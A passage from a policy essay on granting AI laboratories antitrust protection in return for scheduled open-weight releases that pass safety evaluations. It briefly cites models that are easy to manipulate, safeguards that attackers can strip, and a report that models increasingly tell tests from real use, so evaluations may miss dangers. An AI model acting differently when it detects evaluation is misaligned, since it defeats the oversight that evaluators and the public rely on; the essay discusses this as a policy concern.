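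Cooperation among leading companies could help them exclude rivals, and publishing models on a predictable schedule addresses this weakness. Anyone with servers can offer a published model to customers, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Start-ups could also plan their products around the next release. Tests cited in the plan found DeepSeek's models much easier to manipulate than American ones. This difference matters mostly to honest businesses, whose systems an outsider might hijack, because criminals would remove the safeguards from either kind of model.

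GPT-6.2 Astra might pass an evaluation with its safeguards on, but the Zero Energy result suggests that it would fail with them off. Evaluators should therefore test a model as an attacker would use it, with safeguards removed and after further training. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even this testing could miss a danger and lead to a mistaken release of open weights that could not be reversed.

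Congress would also have to decide what happens when a model fails. If the laboratory kept its antitrust protection anyway, it could cooperate with its largest rivals for years without publishing anything. Congress could let the protection lapse unless the laboratory publishes a weaker model that passes.

Small open-weight developers would gain little directly, because antitrust law seldom threatens a company without market power. They would benefit more if passing the same evaluation protected them from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. But if the evaluators made a mistake, the victims might have nobody to sue.
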